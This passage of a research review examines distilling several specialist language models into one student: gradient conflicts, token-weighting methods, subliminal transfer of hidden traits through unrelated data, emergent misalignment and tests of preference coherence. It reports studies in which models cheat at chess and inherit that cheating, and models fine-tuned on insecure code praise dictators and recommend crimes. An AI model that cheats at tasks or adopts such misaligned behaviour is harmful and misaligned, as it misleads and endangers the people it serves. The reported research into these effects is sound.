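Distilling from either the mathematics teacher or the medical teacher alone raised the student's medical score, but distilling from both lowered it below its starting point. A student distilled from the mathematics and programming teachers scored slightly higher in both subjects than students trained in only one.

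Tian and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which training steps change the parameters. Two gradients conflict when a step along one partly undoes a step along the other. The researchers compared the gradients that two teachers would produce for the same student answers, and sorted batches of answers into five groups by how strongly the teachers disagreed. In mathematics, the share of batches with conflicting gradients rose from 24% in the group with the least disagreement to 40% in the group with the most. In medicine, it rose from 46% to 76%.

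The ROAD MOPD method has the other domains' teachers score each answer too. It strengthens a token's reward when the teachers have moved in the same direction from the starting model, and weakens it when they have moved in opposite directions. It also removes part of any gradient that would push the student away from another domain's teacher. The student trained this way had a medical score of 48.2 when it also learned mathematics and 47.8 when it also learned programming, about as high as with the medical teacher alone.

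The two papers' findings are compatible, partly because the papers measure different things. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.50, while one teacher gives it 0.52 and another 0.48. On Gao and colleagues' measure, the disagreement is only 0.08, far below their threshold of 1. Yet one teacher pushes the token's probability up and the other pushes it down. Small disagreements can therefore produce opposing updates, especially once the student is close to both teachers.

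The studies also differed in where their teachers came from. All of Gao and colleagues' specialists started from the same model as the student. Tian and colleagues' mathematics and programming specialists started from Qwen3-4B, but their medical teacher came from the larger Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues' experiment showed that an outside teacher can badly disrupt training.

But the medical teacher's origin cannot be the whole explanation, since that teacher worked well on its own. Tian and colleagues also trained a smaller student, and none of the teachers had been trained from that student's base model. Joint training with medicine still made it slightly better at mathematics and worse at medicine. Testing a medical specialist trained from Qwen3-4B would help show how much of the harm comes from the subject and how much from the teacher's origin.

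Unequal shares of the training signal may also contribute. When Tian and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' rebalancing method to the programming and medical teachers, the medical score rose from 40.75 to 47.3, nearly matching a student distilled from the medical teacher alone. But with all three teachers, the same method lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.8. Rebalancing can therefore sometimes recover most of the lost performance, but not reliably when the teachers are less alike.

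### Letting every specialist score every token

Choosing a teacher by domain label is awkward when a prompt belongs to several domains. *Distill What You Trust* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a mathematical derivation, a check in code and an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The paper's method, TrustMOPD, uses no labels and sets each specialist's weight separately for every token.

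Each specialist's weight depends on how far its next-token preferences have moved from those of the shared starting model. On average, each specialist has moved furthest on prompts from its own domain. Some specialists have moved further than others on all prompts, so the method divides each specialist's movement by that specialist's average. It then raises these scores to the seventh power and rescales them to sum to one. Scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, for example, become weights of about 75%, 21% and 4%.

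With prompts that each came from a single domain, TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap between the starting model and Gao and colleagues' specialists. Routing prompts by label closed 94%, and weighting the specialists equally closed 54.4%. When most of the training prompts combined two skills, TrustMOPD closed 98.0%, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative without labels.

On prompts that combined mathematics with formatting instructions, the mathematics specialist had 51% of the weight on average and the instruction-following specialist had 38%. In one answer, the mathematics specialist's weight peaked around the numbers in the calculation, and the instruction-following specialist had the most weight once the result was written. So the student learns from different specialists within a single answer.

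Distilling several specialists into one model works well when they contribute different skills. But when they have different priorities, the largest weight goes to whichever specialist has moved furthest relative to its own average, which isn't evidence that its priorities are better. The distillation target is also a geometric pool whose weights vary with the input, so it can contain preference cycles even if no specialist's preferences do.

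*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* also proposes a consensus method, C-MOPD, in which every teacher scores every token and each reward is +1, −1 or 0. The reward is +1 if all the teachers give the token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if they all give it a lower one. If the teachers are split, the domain's own specialist sets the reward by the same comparison, unless another teacher's probability differs from the student's in the opposite direction by a factor of more than about 2.2, in which case the reward is 0.

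With one mathematics specialist and one programming specialist as teachers, C-MOPD scored 32.9% on a programming benchmark, compared with 27.9% for plain MOPD. Its gains on the other eight benchmarks were at most two points. A stricter version, which gave zero reward whenever the teachers disagreed at all, did no better than plain MOPD. Late in training, more than 90% of its tokens had zero reward.

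That figure is much higher than Gao and colleagues' 0.62% of disputed tokens because it includes every case like the one with probabilities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. As the student settles between its teachers, nearly every token has one teacher on each side. Most of these splits may be too small to affect the student's behavior.

### What tests in separate domains miss

Under routing, a student that perfectly copies specialists with incompatible priorities also copies the conflict between them. This conflict cannot show up in a table of scores by domain, because the student matches each specialist on that specialist's own benchmarks.

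Even some problems with skills don't show up in such tables. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested students on tasks that combine skills learned from separate teachers. One student improved on every benchmark for programming and for long documents, but did no better than its starting model on programming tasks that involved long documents. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

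Even within mathematics, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on problems like those in training, but scored 2% to 16% below the starting model on harder competition problems. Combining a more capable teacher with broader training data removed this loss. The effect of broader data on priorities is less clear, because a prompt where two specialists' priorities conflict may have no correct answer to learn.

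A coding request with conflicting instructions would test this. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a date-reading function so that all its tests pass, but to change no more than three lines, and the fix needs five. The model can make the full fix and exceed the limit, stay within the limit and leave a test failing, or stop and ask the user which instruction matters more.

A programming specialist trained to make tests pass would probably make the full repair, while an instruction-following specialist trained to satisfy explicit constraints would probably respect the limit. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to handle conflicts between domains among the decisions this kind of training requires. With routing, whoever labels such a prompt "programming" or "instruction following" makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

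An experimenter could present the same request once as a bug report in a code repository, with a log of the failing tests, and once as a chat message with a numbered list of instructions. Both specialists should answer first, to confirm that they disagree and that each makes the same choice in both settings. The starting model and models distilled from only one specialist should also answer, as controls.

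If the student of both specialists made the full repair in the repository but respected the limit in the chat, and no other student did, its incoherence would probably come from combining the specialists. Varying the number of extra lines and failing tests would show how much its choices differ between the two settings. For example, the student might accept two extra lines to pass one more test in the repository, but none in the chat. Offering the three responses in pairs would also reveal any preference cycle within a setting.

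## Can the student acquire a disposition that none of its teachers had?

A student can acquire a tendency that none of its teachers showed in at least three ways. The rule that combines the teachers may make a choice common that was rare for every teacher. A single response may mix the teachers' words into something none of them would write. Or the student may extend what it learned to new questions in a way its teachers would not. An experimenter can detect the first two by sampling from the combined teachers before training a student, but the third appears only in the trained student.

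### Compromises and mixtures

The simplest compromise is the middle option in the left-middle-right example, which the geometric pool favors although neither teacher does. Finding such a compromise depends partly on whether the rule combines single tokens or whole responses. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) studies this by combining a model's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Suppose the physicist prompt leads to Albert Einstein 90% of the time, the author prompt leads to Albert Camus equally often, and each leads to George Gamow, a physicist who wrote popular books, the other 10%. A geometric pool of whole names almost always gives Gamow, because no other name is likely under both prompts. A geometric pool of single tokens gives Gamow only 10% of the time, because "Albert" is the likely first token under both prompts.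 The other 90% of the time it starts with "Albert" and then picks Einstein or Camus at random.

Combining tokens can also produce responses that contradict themselves. *DUET* (2026) describes a way to make a model stop answering questions about Harry Potter by distilling from a copy that has been told not to. In one experiment, the student had three such teachers. One was told to answer as if it had never known the books, another to decline politely, and the third to refuse for policy reasons. If each sentence of a two-sentence refusal took its style from a teacher chosen at random, two thirds of the refusals would combine two styles. Some would deny any knowledge of the books and then cite a policy against discussing them, which none of the three teachers would do.

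The student trained on three teachers did worse than the one trained on a single teacher because it still revealed more. Its answers scored 8.3 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 4.3 for the single-teacher student and 32.1 for the original model. *DUET* suggests that the teachers' inconsistent top choices made the target unclear. The score doesn't measure whether the student's refusals mix styles, so this is only indirect evidence of mixing.

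### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The clearest evidence that students learn more than their training data seem to contain comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. In the original example, as summarized in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, without the instruction, then named owls as its favorite animal more often. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

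Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. As Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe it, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

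δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, J would not describe the teacher's outputs and the argument would fail.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average change that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes in a model's internal activity. Adding this change, called a steering vector, to the original model made it favor cats without any instruction. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. Some instructions, such as those about raccoons and giraffes, had steering vectors that did not change the model's stated favorite, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

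Subliminal learning is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's parameters instead of all the parameters, and only when the addition was neither too small nor too large. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. They trained one set of students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard instruction that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The students named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when tested with that instruction, but in below 1% when the instruction introduced them as Qwen. The two instructions differed only in the name and the company, so the students' behavior was also extremely inconsistent across contexts.

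The shared-start condition also has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered many subjects.

Subliminal learning by itself passes on a trait that the teacher had. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated in every game of a chess task. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model, but still less often than their teacher.

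### When a different trait comes through

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked whether a student might pick up a trait other than its teacher's. They gave each teacher an instruction to love one color, animal or city, and trained a student on the teacher's unrelated outputs, such as numbers or program code. They then measured how much training had raised the probability of every option in the category, not just the teacher's favorite:

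SL(z, z′) = E_q log( p_z(z′ | q) / p_0(z′ | q) )

Here z is the teacher's trait, z′ is a possible answer, p_0 is the starting model, p_z is the student, and E_q is the average over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" With 30 traits in each category, these numbers form a 30-by-30 transfer matrix. The diagonal entries measure the ordinary subliminal effect, and the other entries measure what else changed.

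Zhao and Zhong built 30 matrices with different models, categories and kinds of training text, which gave 900 teacher-student pairs. In 678 pairs (75.3%), at least one rival answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 pairs, a rival from the same group, such as another shade of red, gained more. The teacher's trait gained the most in 222 pairs, compared with about 30 expected by chance, so students do learn about their teacher's trait, but imprecisely.

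An answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be rare, so a gain in log-probability does not by itself show a preference. Zhao and Zhong therefore also compared the students' final probabilities in a subset of 90 cases. In 72 of them, a rival was more likely than the teacher's trait.

The student of a teacher that loved vermilion, an orange-red, shows how this happens during training. By step 50, red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion had all become more likely than in a control student, by similar amounts. Red and scarlet then increased more than the other two. By the end, red was about 54,000 times as likely as in the control student, scarlet about 500 times, and vermilion only 1.2 times.

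Red gained the most, but scarlet became the most likely answer. It had 82.9% of the probability that the student gave to the 30 colors, compared with 17.0% for red and 0.0014% for vermilion. Before training, the most likely answer was blue, at 88.5%. So the student's favorite was neither its teacher's nor the starting model's. These shares cover only exact one-word answers and might differ in ordinary conversation.

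Zhao and Zhong also gave single teachers two favorite colors at once. They drew 50 pairs of colors whose instructions changed the model's internal activity in similar directions, which they called aligned, and 50 opposed pairs, whose instructions changed it in opposite directions relative to the average color. They compared each student with a control whose teacher loved "two colors" without naming them:

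| | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both colors rose | 44% | 34% |
| One rose and the other fell | 22% | 58% |
| Both fell | 34% | 8% |
| Average difference between the two gains | 3.05 | 5.38 |

In an earlier run with red and cerulean, a sky blue, red gained the most of all 30 colors and cerulean came 21st.

Both colors came from one teacher's instruction, so these results are only suggestive for a student with several teachers. Zhao and Zhong also trained each pair only once. They compared all 100 students with the same control, so a color that fell relative to this control may still have risen relative to the starting model.

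The argument about small training steps may explain why separate teachers could have a similar effect. Suppose two teachers start from the student's parameters. Relative to an average color, one changes the outputs by 3 units towards red and the other by 1 unit towards cerulean, and the cosine between these directions is −0.5. A student that matches their average moves (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25 units towards red, but (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 units towards cerulean. It likes cerulean less than an average student would, although one of its teachers loved cerulean and the other was not instructed to dislike it.

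A small experiment could test this. The experimenter would give one teacher a preference for red and another a preference for cerulean, train a student on an equal mix of their number sequences, and compare it with students trained on each teacher's sequences alone.

### Why incompatible teachers can cancel out

Chauhan and Shah combined separate teachers in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the digit outputs only. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. Its digit outputs then classified 64.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

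They then added teachers that had started from other random parameters, and trained the student to match the average of all the teachers' spare outputs:

| Teachers | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 2 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 19.8% |

The averaged outputs contained about as much information about the digits with five teachers as with one, but the student could no longer use it. A network's spare outputs can be interpreted only through its own internal code, and networks with different random starts develop different codes. The same pattern in the spare outputs might correspond to round strokes in one network and straight strokes in another. A student that adjusts its early layers to match an average of several codes learns none of them, so its untrained digit outputs no longer receive features they can use.

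Averaging also makes the outputs less varied, which might have weakened the signal. But when Chauhan and Shah scaled the average of five teachers back up, accuracy fell further, to about 14%. They also varied how far a single teacher's starting parameters were from the student's. As the distance grew, the student's accuracy and the similarity of the two networks' internal activity both fell, with a correlation of 0.98 between them.

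Chauhan and Shah suggest that distilling from several teachers could therefore protect a student from hidden traits, but they have not tested this in language models. The protection would probably be weak when laboratories combine specialists in the usual way, because they train the specialists from the same model as the student. The specialists' internal codes should be similar enough for hidden traits to add up or oppose each other, as the colors did. Hidden traits should cancel out more when the teachers come from unrelated model families, but the student might then lose useful habits too.

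A student that fails to learn a habit all its teachers share can appear to have acquired a new disposition. If every teacher has learned to urge patients to see a doctor and the student doesn't pick this up, it may seem to have become reckless in a way no teacher was, when it has only kept the starting model's behavior.

Consensus rules also suppress hidden traits, such as the animal preferences in Narang and colleagues' experiments. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this only as preventing the traits from being expressed, and a student can have a trait without expressing it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained models on number sequences and looked for the teacher's trait in the changes to the student's parameters. For all students of the six main traits, their method ranked the trait among the top ten of 12,688 English words,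 even when the trait did not appear in the system's generated images.

### Broad lessons from narrow data

In subliminal learning, the teacher has the trait, or at least a similar one. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a new disposition, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many other kinds. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) stresses that the training data contained none of this behavior. But in its own tests, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently,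 and models could learn the coding task without becoming misaligned if training stopped earlier.

Betley and colleagues later reported related cases under the name "weird generalization". In one, they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer questions about other subjects as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as having this persona only if it gives a year in the 1800s as its own present when asked what year it is. Avoiding the question does not count.

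Both findings are about fine-tuning data, and neither involves a composite of disagreeing teachers. They matter here because distillation often removes context that would make a teacher's behavior innocent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that in one of the original controls, the insecure code came with a request for educational examples, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. A well-behaved teacher might be instructed to write vulnerable code for a security course, and a laboratory might then train a student on the code without the instruction. The student would receive much the same data as the model that praised dictators, although its teacher would never praise them.

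The reason narrow training affects behavior so widely is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Nadaf contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, the model treats its training data as evidence about what kind of author it should imitate, and that author's character then affects everything it writes. On the accumulation account, the parameters that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behavior too.

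If the inference account is right, several teachers could together suggest an author that none of them resembles. For example, one teacher might use old names for birds, another might measure distances in leagues, and a third might write "to-day". If a nineteenth-century author is ten times as likely as a modern one to have each habit, and the student initially gives such an author a probability of 0.1%, then one habit raises this to 1%, two to 9% and all three to 50%. This assumes that the habits are independent evidence and that the student attributes them to one author rather than learning to tell its teachers apart.

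Nadaf's own experiments provide some support. Spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than two controls could explain. One control added together the parameter changes from separate subjects, and the other used equally varied harmless data. So a student distilled from several specialists, each with a narrow fault in a different field, might acquire a broad fault. But Nadaf tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters, and in that model the insecure code caused no more visible misalignment than the educational version.

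How far a trained behavior spreads may be predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models showed a trained behavior on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. Plotted against each other after a standard transformation, the two rates fell close to a straight line, which was similar for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers made the line less steep, so the models learned the behavior but showed it less often on other subjects.

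### A test for a new disposition

Suppose a student of three teachers declines to discuss wills in 18 of 300 conversations, while each teacher declines in none of 300. These counts don't show that the habit is new. A teacher that declines just under 1% of the time could produce no refusals in 300 tries, and a combining rule or low-temperature sampling can amplify a rare tendency. The experimenter should directly read the teachers' probabilities of refusing, and vary the wording and setting to see whether a small change makes a teacher refuse.

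The next step is to find out which other models have the habit:

| What else declines to discuss wills? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The starting model | The student lost a habit that its teachers had learned |
| A teacher, after a small change in the prompt | The student shows a rare tendency more often |
| The teachers' combined distribution, sampled directly | The combining rule created a compromise or a mixture |
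| A student of one teacher alone | The student generalized from that teacher, and disagreement was not needed |
| A student trained on the starting model's own answers | The training procedure caused it |
| Only some students from repeated training runs | Noise |
| Every student of all three teachers, and nothing else | A new disposition that depends on the combination |

If the combined distribution also declines, the probability each teacher assigns to the whole response shows whether it is a compromise or a mixture. A compromise is a response that every teacher could plausibly produce. In a mixture, each part is likely for some teacher, but the whole is very unlikely for all of them.

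Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. As a control, they trained another student on the starting model's own answers to the same questions. Its accuracy was 26.6%, so the training procedure alone did not explain the improvement.

To rule out noise, the experimenter should change the student's random seed and generate new training data for each run. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed used in training. Their result with the ChatGPT and Qwen instructions is also a reason to test the student with and without the instructions it had in training. An experimenter who checks a hundred habits will find a few that look new by chance, so they should retest any habit found on one set of questions with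 a different set.

The training data can also show whether a habit came from a teacher. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the instruction that would make the starting model most likely to write the data. When they used it on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, 18 of the 20 instructions it found named the right animal. The method sometimes succeeded even when the student had not picked up the preference. If it recovered an instruction to avoid legal topics from one teacher's answers, the refusals about wills would probably not be new.

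### Are any of these dispositions really new?

Every case so far could be a distortion of something a teacher already had. The middle option was each teacher's second choice, scarlet is close to vermilion, and the chess students cheated less than their teacher did. Emergent misalignment may also fit this pattern, since Nadaf found a matching structure in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking this structure during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none, and activating it in the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have removed more than the cause of the broad misalignment.

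A language model gives every possible response some probability, so any habit of the student exaggerates something its teachers could have written. In this weak sense, the skeptic is always right that the student acquires nothing new. The claim is interesting only if we can predict the student's behavior from the teachers' internal states. Zhao and Zhong tested something like this by adding each teacher's change in internal activity to the starting model and recording which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these shifts and what the students learned ranged from 0.35 for trees to 0.81 for colors. The teacher's internal activity therefore predicted much of the apparent novelty for colors but left much of it unexplained for trees.

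Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues rules out a different skeptical claim, that distillation can only bring out what was already in the starting model. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random parameters, which no model could have encountered before. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary questions, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned something that the starting model lacked, but the teacher already had all of it.

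A student of several teachers would refute the skeptic if it had a stable habit that no student of a single teacher has and that none of the teachers' internal changes promotes. One of Zhao and Zhong's runs hints at what this might look like. They told a teacher to keep January and September in mind, and in its student at least two other months gained more than either. But this was one run with one teacher, and the other months may simply be similar to the intended ones, as scarlet is to vermilion.

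## How coherent are language models, which imitate millions of disagreeing authors?

Before any distillation, a language model learns during pretraining to predict text written by people who disagree about religion, politics and much else. Pretraining minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as training a student on its teachers' responses. If imitating a disagreeing crowd makes a network incoherent, ordinary language models should already be incoherent.

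The formula for a student that infers which teacher it is continuing also applies to language models, with authors in place of teachers. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites theoretical work that similarly describes a model as learning many possible characters during pretraining and playing one of them in a given conversation.

But authors differ from neural teachers. A laboratory can ask a teacher the same question a thousand times and read off its probability for every option, whereas an author leaves only texts, mostly on subjects the author picked, that show the word chosen at each position but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Hardly anyone has written down choices between X and Y, Y and Z, and Z and X, so a cycle in the authors' combined preferences would leave little trace in the data, and the model has to infer most comparisons. Authors also agree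 far more than teachers A, B and C do; for example, almost everyone would prefer receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth.

Pretraining produces a base model, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, treats an instruction as text to continue rather than a command to carry out. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions with good responses, and on people's judgments about which responses are better. This also pushes the model toward coherence, because it teaches the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Most research on the preferences of language models tests them after this stage, so it measures the combined effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

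### Fitting one utility function

The best-known test comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 outcomes and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times with the outcomes in each order, and treated the share of answers favoring an outcome as the probability that the model preferred it. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, fitted provisional utilities, and then asked mostly about pairs that looked close or included outcomes with few comparisons.

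They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next. For outcome x it follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons they had left out.

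As models became more capable, the predictions improved and preference cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting to save from a fire. Larger models from different developers had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their pretraining data overlap, in which case part of the ranking comes from the people who wrote the training text. Similar training after pretraining could also explain it.

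A low cycle rate is weaker evidence of a unified agent than it looks, because broad agreement among the authors can produce one without anything in the network that reconciles them. Suppose that 95% of authors prefer X to Y, 95% prefer Y to Z, and 99.5% prefer X to Z. A model that answered every question as a different random author would produce a cycle only 0.7% of the time. Some of the improvement with scale may also come from larger models understanding the outcomes better.

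### Why a good fit is not enough

A test of held-out predictions can detect a Condorcet cycle. The Thurstonian model, if fitted to the majority choices of A, B and C, would give X, Y and Z equal means, much as the reward model gave them equal scores, so it would predict no better than a coin toss.

However, a good fit to the formula does not distinguish one noisy agent from a crowd. Suppose each author has fixed utilities, and the authors' utilities for any outcome follow a bell curve, independently of their utilities for the other outcomes. A model that picks an author at random for each question, and answers as that author would, then fits the formula perfectly. The means are the authors' average utilities, and the variances measure how much the authors disagree.

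A fit also applies only to the setting in which the questions were asked. Mazeika and colleagues varied the setting for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, relabeling the options, and placing the questions after long programming logs. The fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated across all these changes. This is good evidence that the models are consistent across contexts, but only when the change in context gives them no reason to answer as someone else.

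When told to answer as a particular politician, a model produced quite different rankings. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So a network with a stable default ranking can still produce the rankings of people who disagree with that ranking. This is harmless when a user asks for it, but it would be input-dependent incoherence if a faint cue, such as a legal term in a medical question, had the same effect.

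Mazeika and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to distilling a disagreeing crowd. They had Llama 3.3 70B simulate citizens with ages, jobs and incomes from US census data and randomly assigned political parties. Six of these simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions. They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares, so the training target was an arithmetic pool of the votes.

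On questions held out from training, the student's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of free-form answers in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Pooled votes can contain preference cycles, but Mazeika and colleagues reported no cycle rate for either the votes or the trained student, so we don't know whether training made the student's preferences more or less coherent.

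### Indifferent or incoherent?

*AI Revealed Preferences* asked models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In the experiment that found the correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles, the tasks were questions to answer, most of them from Quora. A second experiment used work tasks from 44 occupations.

Some models strongly favored either the first or the second position, picking it at least 76% of the time when the options were otherwise equally attractive. Without those models, the correlation for the questions weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models, so the trend there is fairly robust. For the work tasks, it was −0.25 across 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from zero and leaves the trend in doubt.

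Position bias creates cycles in *AI Revealed Preferences* because the experiment put the options in random order. A model that always picks the first option is therefore choosing randomly between tasks, so a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the same model would have a 50:50 tie on every pair and look indifferent. They argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, because treating it this way made the utilities predict held-out choices better. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts the cycles as incoherence whatever their cause.

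Position effects are better read as indifference if they appear only in close calls. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports this pattern. Buchanan and Foster offered models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation to measure its risk, and showed each pair in both orders. When one investment had a higher return and lower risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 pairs across seven open-weight models. It decided 14% of choices when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally good.

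### What each axiom can detect

Buchanan and Foster also scored 12 models on six axioms from the economic theory of choice. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Axiom | What the test checks | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the options on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same investment under two labels gets equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
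| Monotonicity | An investment with a higher return and lower risk wins | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse to a better investment passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

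A Condorcet cycle would necessarily violate only one of these, transitivity. Coin tosses would score 0.5 on it, because the test counts only triples in which the model has chosen A over B and B over C, and then checks whether it chooses A over C. The lowest score, 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, is far above that, but it still means that the model failed to choose A over C in one such triple in seven. The task also makes transitivity easy, since any fixed way of weighing two numbers produces a ranking.

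The completeness test checks a much narrower property than completeness in the money-pump arguments. A committee whose members have vetoes would pass the test by naming either of two pizzas, even if it couldn't rank them.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option not change the odds between the existing ones, may be the most useful axiom for detecting that a model is imitating a mix of authors. Suppose half the authors rank three options Z-X-Y and the other half rank them Y-X-Z. They split evenly between X and Y, but when Z is also available, nobody chooses X. A geometric pool with fixed weights would keep the odds between X and Y the same.

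In Buchanan and Foster's test, though, the third investment was worse than both of the others in return and risk, so hardly any author would choose it, and a model that answered as a random author would nearly pass. The low scores therefore suggest that the models are sensitive to how the menu looks, and disagreement among authors isn't needed to explain them. Indecisive models also score higher on both this measure and reflexivity, because both scores depend on how far the log odds shift. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on both and responded least to differences in return.

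### Outcomes that change step by step

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences extend to outcomes slightly different from those listed in *Utility Engineering*. They took outcomes from that paper and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder that might run from a useless generator to an excellent one. They checked the ladders with another model and kept 100.

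They compared all seven versions in each ladder with 30 other outcomes, which gives each ladder 30 curves with one win rate per version. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the versions improve. It fails if, for example, the fourth version beats an outcome 50% of the time and the better fifth version beats it only 48% of the time.

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. Their accuracy in direct comparisons did not carry over reliably to choices between one of those versions and something else.

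This conflicts less with a cycle rate below 1% than it seems to. A curve has six steps and fails if any one of them goes down, so if the dips were independent, about 8% of steps going down would produce the average score. A dip from 50% to 48% is also not a preference cycle. Still, the ladders are a stricter test, and they show that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes can fail on close variants of those outcomes.

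However, some of this apparent coherence may just be a lack of response to the changes, because the score also passes flat curves. A model that rejects all seven versions every time has a win rate of zero throughout and counts as coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58.0% of them had a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning passed on only 25.3% of curves, although 86.1% had a clear trend.

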